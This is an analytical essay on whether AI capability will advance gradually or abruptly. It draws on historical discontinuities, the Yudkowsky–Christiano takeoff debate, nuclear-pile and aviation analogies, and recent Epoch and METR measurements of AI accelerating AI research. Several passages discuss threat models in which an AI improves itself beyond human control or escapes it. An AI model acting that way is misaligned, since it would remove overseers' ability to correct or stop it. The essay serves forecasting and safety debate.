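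The telegraph shows that the objection is serious. The first Atlantic cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of a short message, but the project found no discontinuity of even ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the bandwidth-distance product, which measures how much information a system can carry and how far. An author can therefore cite the history of telecommunications for either conclusion. The choice of metrics can also inflate the number of jumps. Four of the ten large events come from records for crossing the Atlantic, although the project limits the problem by counting each event once, even if it affects several metrics.

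In reply to similar criticism, Korzekwa said his patterns describe what usually happens and are not laws of technology. Nuclear weapons were an exception to his pattern of poor first versions, and he thought the reasons were clear. In its article on the cost of nuclear weapons, AI Impacts also argues that looking for smooth metrics is useful because people can forecast them and so avoid surprises.

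This defence works only if forecasters can pick the right metric in advance. They could have done so for the transatlantic flight, because they knew an aircraft needed enough range, but not for nuclear weapons, because no trend in conventional explosives pointed to fission.

### A survey that did not start from jumps

The project's researchers call their results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because they chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Nuño Sempere, who had separately studied jumps in ship size, tried to avoid this bias. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably were not thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped.

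He thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had shown a jump in progress, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps or possible jumps as big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. The big ones included aviation, because of the Wright brothers, and nuclear technology. He rated the steam engine as a possible jump of medium size and the telephone as probably not a jump.

Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 4 technologies out of 50, or 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of AI Impacts' trends. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that he thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found large, robust discontinuities in three. This is close to a third, but seven cases are too few to confirm his guess.

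His list of whole technologies is less biased than a list of suspected jumps, but he had no measurements for most of them and relied on his own judgement. He acknowledged that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. He rated the MOSFET, the type of transistor that enabled modern chips, as a possible big jump, but this is doubtful. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and computing power per dollar improved at about the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

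Sempere's figures also cover the whole history of a technology, so the chance of a jump in any one decade is much lower. He estimated an annual chance of about 1 per cent for technologies that jump at all, and roughly 0.1 per cent for technologies in general. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some point, but said he had not reached this figure in a principled way.

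### Regular trends and ordinary noise

Many technologies improve at a fairly steady rate for decades. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in telecommunications, the energy of particle accelerators, or its two AI trends, chess and image recognition. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each technology. They modelled each cost as a random walk with drift, in which the cost changes each year by an average percentage plus a random shock whose effect persists. When they forecast later costs from the earlier part of each record, the errors were about as large as the model predicted.

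This approach compares a surprise with the usual variation in a trend, while AI Impacts compares it with the average rate of progress. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose two technologies have random yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but one improves by an average of 1 per cent a year and the other by 10 per cent. A ten-year discontinuity means 11 years' progress in one year. Ignoring compounding, the slow technology needs a gain of at least 11 per cent, which is one standard deviation above its average and happens about one year in six. The fast one needs a gain of at least 110 per cent, which is ten standard deviations above and almost never happens.

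AI Impacts' robustness test should remove many of the false alarms in slow, noisy trends. But no such test corrects for the opposite problem, that jumps in very fast trends are hardly ever large enough to count. If a metric normally doubles every year, it has to improve about 2,000-fold in one year to count as even a ten-year discontinuity. A 100-fold improvement in that year would put it less than six years ahead of trend, although the technology's users would certainly notice.

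## What can the aeroplane and the nuclear pile show about AI?

People who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance have argued about the first nuclear pile since 2008, and later about the Wright Flyer. Both machines show that a small change can carry a technology across a threshold, but neither had much practical effect until years afterwards. Each is a good guide to AI only if AI resembles it in ways that the history of invention cannot establish.

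### The pile as a model of self-improvement

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design would go from modest to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours, inside a single project. One of his analogies was Chicago Pile-1, which its builders enlarged layer by layer until the multiplication factor, *k*, passed 1.

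In the AI version, *k* is how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If human researchers make an AI one unit better, that helps the AI find *k* more units, which help it find *k*² more, and so on. If *k* stays below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) units, so a *k* of 0.5 doubles what the researchers achieve and a *k* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *k* stays at 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

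Hanson also expected fast change. The shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such shift might cut the economy's doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected many organisations to trade tools and copy one another, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest.

His counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use each new tool to build the next one faster, yet his team never pulled far ahead of the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because the tools had left the engineers' brains unchanged. In the terms of the pile, Engelbart's *k* was below 1. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that pointing to a feedback loop proves little without an estimate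 of the loop's strength.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a new argument for expecting gradual progress. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier, and that this weaker AI will already change the world almost as much.

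He also argued from competition. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world. Whoever did so would make enormous profits for six months. When the rewards are this large, many developers compete for them, which leaves few large gains for any one developer to seize.

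Christiano's test for a "slow" takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects that it will. World output has recently grown by about 3 to 4 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 20 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

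Christiano chose the test partly because he thought that output doubling in one year, without first doubling over four, would be more abrupt than anything in economic history. But AI Impacts found two possible precedents in one set of estimates, both from around the beginning of farming. In each, output doubled within some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he doubted the ancient figures. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is partly one of degree.

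The test measures AI's effect on the economy, not its ability. Yudkowsky thinks that laws and slow institutions will keep most of AI's benefits out of the economic statistics. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay comes afterwards. His main forecast in 2021 was that the economy would keep growing by about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone.

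AI could therefore improve smoothly and still fail Christiano's test. If AI systems doubled in ability every year and companies took five years to adopt each one, the newest system would be 32 times as capable as the one then affecting output. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would be earlier evidence in Christiano's favour.

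### Almost critical and almost flying

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in an online discussion. He accepted that a slightly worse system usually comes first, but denied that it must have nearly the same effect. He agreed that a pile just short of sustaining a reaction had existed before the first critical one, but "one hour earlier". The Wrights had also built prototypes before the Flyer, he said, but these were not working aeroplanes that merely flew 80 per cent slower.

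He concluded that a precursor with 95 per cent of a technology may have less than 10 per cent of its effect. He said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky relied most on a biological example. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. In *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano gives this example some weight but thinks it leaves out what evolution was selecting for. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain still shows that a small change in design can open up many new abilities at once.

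The history of both machines supports his general point better than his details. The Wrights' 1902 glider had already flown under control, and Langley's 1896 model had flown under power, so earlier machines already had several of the Flyer's abilities. The Chicago team laid about two layers in a twelve-hour shift, so their pile was one layer short of its final height for around six hours. They had also known since the summer that their best materials would sustain a reaction in a large enough pile.

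A more serious problem for his argument is that neither the half-watt pile nor the Flyer had a large effect on the world when it crossed its threshold, although what each machine could do changed suddenly. The atomic bomb is a better example of a sudden change in the world, and it depended on the energy stored in the nucleus as well as on a threshold.

### How fast is a takeoff just above the threshold?

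Christiano replied to the example of the nuclear pile by arguing that a slow version of self-improvement would come first. If one AI could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would therefore have escaped control first. He thought that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could in principle start such a process with a little engineering, but far too slowly to matter. On this view, the important threshold is the point where AI improves itself faster than the rest of civilisation advances.

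A short calculation shows why this matters. If each round of improvement takes a time *τ* and multiplies the rate of progress by *k*, that rate doubles in

*τ* × ln 2 / ln *k*.

The table applies this to rounds that last a month.

| *k* | Rounds needed to double | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 70 | 5.8 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 1 | 1 month |

If human researchers were already doubling the rate of progress every year, an AI with a *k* of 1.01 would make little difference. Its *k* would have to reach about 1.06 for self-improvement alone to match their pace.

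Yudkowsky objected that a pile behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He was right, but the difference takes about 1,000 neutron generations to become large. In Chicago Pile-1, 1,000 generations took less than two minutes, even with the delayed neutrons. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 1,000 rounds would take 83 years.

For AI to take off as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects, and for the reason that a pile does, several things have to be true:

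- **Improvements must produce more improvements of the same kind.** One neutron is as good as another, but AI progress includes better chips, data and algorithms, which may not speed one another up equally. Yudkowsky himself doubted in 2021 that anybody could plot overall AI progress on a single scale, which makes it hard to say what his *k* would measure.
- ***k* must stay above 1.** The Chicago pile's *k* hardly changed while its output grew more than 100,000-fold. AI's *k* could rise as the AI became a better researcher, or fall as it used up the easiest improvements.
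- **Each round must be short.** Delayed neutrons gave Fermi's team time to control the pile. Long experiments, training runs and the building of chip factories could slow AI in a similar way, unless an AI found improvements that did not need them.
- **Developers must miss the approach to 1, or jump over it.** Fermi could predict the critical layer because the neutron count rose steeply beforehand. In the AI model, self-improvement multiplies human progress by 2 when *k* is 0.5, by 10 at 0.9 and by 100 at 0.99, which careful developers should notice. They would get no such warning if one new method raised *k* from 0.5 to 1.2.

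The historical pile supports Yudkowsky's argument least on the last condition. Its builders crossed the threshold in small steps, with instruments designed to detect it, and stopped the reaction the same afternoon.

### Did few people work on flight because it did not pay?

Christiano thought the Flyer fitted his view. It needed great improvement before it mattered to anybody except enthusiasts, and as it improved, aviation became an industry. He thought few people had worked on flight because a first aeroplane was worth so little. From this and similar cases he concluded that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and, with less confidence, that larger rewards attract more people.

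Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that people could find out but hardly anybody knows. He argued that the world spent heavily on ways to travel before 1903 and on weapons before 1942, but little of that money went to aeroplanes or atomic piles. He therefore thinks companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI research and still leave the decisive line of work to a small team.

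The history of flight gives each of them some support. Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department and an excellent engine, while the Wrights spent roughly $1,000 of their own money. The Wrights succeeded largely because they worked on control, which Langley had neglected. More money for flight would not necessarily have gone to the right problem. But the Wrights' success had little effect on the world for years, as Christiano would expect.

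Christiano's rule also depends on how one defines a field. Few people were working on powered aeroplanes in 1903, but many more were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. A critic complained that after any surprise, a gradualist could define the field narrowly enough to make it look uncrowded. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a large field people notice it and invest before it catches up. This is plausible, but people have to know about the new approach to invest in it, and the Wrights kept their aeroplanes so private that many people still doubted their claims in 1908.

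The Wright Flyer is a reassuring precedent for AI only if the first system to cross an important threshold is also weak, needs years of further work, and becomes known to others during those years. The Wrights needed almost two years to learn to turn safely, and each new machine took months to build. A developer can copy an AI system immediately and, if enough computers are available, run it on a hundred times as many processors. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason why a promising first version should need five years to become dangerous.

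The Flyer supports his own view only if some decisive approach to AI remains neglected despite the money invested in the field, and if the first success scales up quickly, which the Flyer itself did not do.

### Does a base rate survive a new mechanism?

Christiano thinks nuclear weapons are the best historical case for an abrupt takeoff, but that people could have foreseen the jump from the physics. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he cites the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, the difficulty of building a weak bomb, and the great military advantage of a weapon that carries more energy. He would find arguments for a fast AI takeoff persuasive if they were nearly this strong, but he thinks they are much weaker.

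He also suggests that the economics changed less abruptly than the physics. By his rough estimate, firebombing cost about $10,000 for each person it killed, and an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. Killing as many people by firebombing would therefore have cost about $1 billion per bomb, or $2 billion for the first two, which was roughly the cost of the whole project.

He thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive. Several readers disagreed, because the United States had such a lead from July 1945 to August 1949 and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. One pointed out that it had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and only slow, vulnerable aircraft to carry them. He thought this made the bomb a poor analogy for AI, since software is trivial to mass-produce once written. If so, a lead in AI could matter sooner than the American lead in bombs did.

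In 2021, Rob Bensinger and Rohin Shah discussed whether AI is more like the bomb or more like the many technologies that improved gradually. Bensinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Shah later led Google DeepMind's paper assuming "approximate continuity". Bensinger accepted that the first general AI would be poor compared with later ones. But he saw no reason it should also be unimpressive compared with the narrower systems before it, since the laws of physics are the same whether or not an invention is the first of its kind.

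Bensinger asked Shah to imagine an alien announcing in 1800 that unknown physics will one day allow a bomb able to destroy a city, and asked how likely the bomb would be to destroy the Earth too. He thought the past sizes of ships and buildings would be almost useless here, while even a little physics, however uncertain, would help a great deal.

Shah would still start with the past. If one technology in 20 had done something comparably extreme, he would give AI a 5 per cent chance of doing so, then adjust that as he learned more. His analogy was a claim that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The claim is unlikely if we know nothing about her, but much more likely if she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise the 5 per cent, but Shah saw nothing equivalent in AI, where future systems might just be larger versions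 of present ones.

To put numbers on such an adjustment, suppose that one technology in 20 jumps, and that 80 per cent of those that jump rely on a newly discovered mechanism, compared with only 10 per cent of those that do not. Learning that a technology has such a mechanism then raises the chance of a jump about sixfold, from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent (0.04/0.135), though the low base rate still keeps it below 50 per cent.

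Bensinger answered that AI did not need a mysterious new mechanism, because human intelligence had already taken over the world once. He said that someone standing in a bookshop should not worry that most shops sell no books. Shah doubted that human-level ability was a special point. Engineers expect nothing remarkable when a bridge first exceeds ten metres, and he thought AI might pass human level just as uneventfully.

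Shah's method is the better one, because it gives an answer when we know little and allows that answer to change. But it also shows the limits of the history of invention as evidence, because past cases such as ships and steam engines can't settle whether general intelligence involves something as new as fission. That is a question about brains and algorithms. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a more modest use for such cases. If they show that great leaps of insight are rare, then a path to general AI that needs no such leap is more likely than one that does. Bensinger replied that this would indicate which path people will probably take, but not how powerful the result will be.

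*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* presents the dispute as a dialogue in which a Gradualist and a Catastrophist argue about future bombs before anyone has discovered fission. Readers should judge the arguments by what the speakers could have known. The exercise is useful, but the choice of technology favours the Catastrophist, since the Gradualist would probably have been right in a similar dialogue about bridges.

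### What do inventors' bad forecasts prove?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the same two inventions to argue instead that nobody should expect a clear sign that general AI is near, though he did not claim that it was. His reason was that the inventors themselves did not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one in 1942.

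Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often tells a similar story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

These forecasts look less foolish in context. Wilbur spoke after the discouraging glider trials of 1901, a few months before the wind tunnel tests explained their results, and our source for the remark is his own recollection in 1908. Fermi gave his estimate before he and others had shown that fission releases neutrons, and he had changed his mind by that summer. Rutherford was right about the nuclear reactions known in 1933, which in any practical experiment used more energy than they released.

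One surprise is also weak evidence that someone forecasts badly. Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. If experts said that each of 100 inventions was fifty years away, and ten arrived within five years, an author could make the experts look foolish by quoting only those ten forecasts.

Overly optimistic forecasts are also easy to find. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Other forecasts were good, such as Compton's 1941 timetable for producing plutonium. A fair test of such forecasts would need a complete set of dated predictions by people working on particular problems, including problems that nobody has solved.

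The failed forecasts apply to AI if its researchers, like Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in early 1939, have yet to make a decisive measurement. Both men changed their minds within months of getting better evidence. That makes an expert's confidence that general AI is decades away less reassuring, but it gives no reason to think the missing evidence will arrive soon or be favourable.

### How authors have used such examples since 2025

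In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, return to nuclear reactors, including the one that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. They use reactors mainly to show how hard it is to control a process that amplifies itself, moves faster than its operators and leaves little room for error. Unlike the 2008 argument, this one does not require AI to cross its threshold without warning, only that people be unable to stop it afterwards. Fermi's team could stop their pile because they understood neutrons well and had kept *k* close to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers understand their systems far less well.

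*The Problem*, another recent statement of the abrupt view, draws on AI's own history. It predicts that systems with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence, and points out that AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI methods improve quickly, the time needed to develop useful products and for people to adopt them will hold back AI's effects.

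Their argument is therefore compatible with a sudden jump in what AI can do. It fails only if an AI can have large effects before companies and governments adopt it, as Yudkowsky expects. People had to rebuild factories to suit electric motors, so the history of electrification is good evidence about AI systems that depend on people to put them to use, but much weaker evidence about any that do not.

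## Has AI progress so far been gradual?

AI has improved quickly but fairly steadily on broad measures of ability since 2024. But on at least one test, the best score rose from almost zero to well over 50% within six months. The same systems can show both patterns, just as the Chicago pile's multiplication factor rose gradually while its output changed abruptly. Rival laboratories have usually been within months of one another. By late 2026, their AI systems seemed to be speeding up AI research, though researchers disagree about how much.

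### A trend that steepened in 2024

No single benchmark, or standard test, can track AI progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets the scale by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

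Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in almost a straight line since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 17 points above GPT-5, a rise of about 16 points a year.

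At 1.9 times the old rate, the 2.4 years to September 2026 brought as much progress as 4.6 years would have before. That put AI about two years ahead of its old trend, but the lead built up gradually. The minimum for a discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey is an advance that arrives ten years early. To meet that threshold, a single model would have to beat the previous record by at least 140 points, which is seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

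The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. A fourth metric, which tests models without external tools, showed no similar acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that writers usually describe AI's history as a long preamble followed by a revolution from about 2012. In that year AlexNet, a neural network built in Toronto, won a contest to label photographs with an error rate of 16.4 per cent. The winning error rates had been 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. At that pace, AlexNet's gain would have taken nearly four years, so it came about three years early. AI Impacts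 was therefore right, by its own definition, to find no discontinuity in image recognition, although two earlier results hardly establish a trend. AlexNet's ideas were mostly old. Networks of the same general kind dated from the 1980s, but their builders had lacked a database of more than a million labelled photographs and processors fast enough to learn from it.

### How long a task can AI finish?

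METR, a nonprofit, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The researchers found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

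METR raised its estimate of how fast AI time horizons were growing after it added longer tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling roughly every three and a half months), compared with threefold before 2024. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning and could not do so for long.

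The index and the horizons agree fairly well. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time. At 14 to 16 points a year, that horizon would double about every four months.

The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by spring 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people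 would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR had timed more able people on the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate too.

Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. METR's (2026) revised estimates put the horizon at about 3½ minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Models therefore crossed most of the range from two to 30 minutes in those two years, so steady improvement would have looked like a burst. This may explain part of the acceleration in METR's chart, but not the acceleration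 in Epoch's index, which does not use human times as its scale.

In November 2026 METR published results on much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

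Naam sees a still larger gap in ordinary work. He estimates from figures published by Google and OpenAI that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on internal research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from Epoch's index and METR's chart are more than 30 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Even so, a chart of clean, checkable tasks is a poor guide to how much of a job AI can take over.

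### How a steady trend produces a sudden score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of play.

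Even this rise put Astra only about three months ahead of the earlier pace. The best score rose by about 7 points a month from March to July. At that rate, Astra's further gain would have taken a little over four months, but it took six weeks. However, the record is too short to show a trend.

A score can jump while the ability behind it improves smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake fails the whole task, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰. If *p* rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the success rate rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. The table shows how the success rate changes if the rate of mistakes halves every four months.

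| Month | Mistakes per step | Success on the 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 8 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 12 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 16 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 20 | 0.625% | 73% | 111 |

The last column, a time horizon measured in steps, doubles about every four months throughout. Someone who watched only the third column would see no progress for months and then a rapid climb. Real agents can notice and recover from mistakes, so few tasks are as unforgiving as this one. Learning to recover might also be a real jump, since it would raise success on many long tasks at once.

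AI researchers had argued about the same effect a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

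Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they rescored the arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

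The jumps still matter despite their finding, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one that is nearly right. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit. The dispute resembles the one over lift and distance in early flight. To predict a leap, a forecaster has to know both the quantity that changes smoothly and the threshold it must cross, and people have usually found the threshold for a new ability only after the ability appeared.

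### How independent are the laboratories?

The lead in AI changes hands often. Epoch AI counted 17 changes between February 2024 and June 2026. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so the two counts must use different rules, perhaps about near ties. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 appeared within two days of each other, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored both at 53 on its own index. Epoch estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models, or roughly five points on Epoch's index.

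Frequent changes of lead show that the laboratories are close, but they also result partly from the timing of releases. If several laboratories follow the same rising trend and release models at different times, the newest model will often be the best. The laboratories also buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so a rival's similar score is weak evidence of independent discovery.

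Reasoning models are a better test, because we can date the steps. OpenAI previewed the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team released previews in November, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, both described their methods. Both had used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found they didn't need the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need.

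Neither company could have copied the other's report, so this seems to be a multiple discovery. But both knew about o1. OpenAI had kept its method and the model's full reasoning secret, but had announced that it used reinforcement learning and that longer training and longer thinking each raised o1's scores. Rivals therefore knew the approach would work, much as Leibniz learned from Newton's series that such results were possible. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Both companies could also draw on public research, which had shown by 2022 that language models do better when they write out their reasoning and that they can learn from their own successful attempts.

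If OpenAI had not built o1, somebody else would probably have built a reasoning model within a year or two. But an advance can be larger than usual even when several teams reach it. Several teams built reasoning models, and these models brought the steeper trend on Epoch's index.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. Cunningham and co-authors judged in a 2026 paper that the feedback loops were strengthening but not yet self-sustaining.

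METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and alarmed people who worry about a fast takeoff. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

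The estimate depends on which models one includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

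This last figure fits Naam's objection that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that starts behind can double its rate of improvement without the world's best models improving any faster. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The economists and METR may both be right, since spending pays for staff, data and experiments as well as training runs.

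Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. METR also said that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

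METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research.

Two weeks later OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which had more data and showed a smaller effect. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running finished models. On OpenAI's version of the index, its best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That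 is only slightly faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year.

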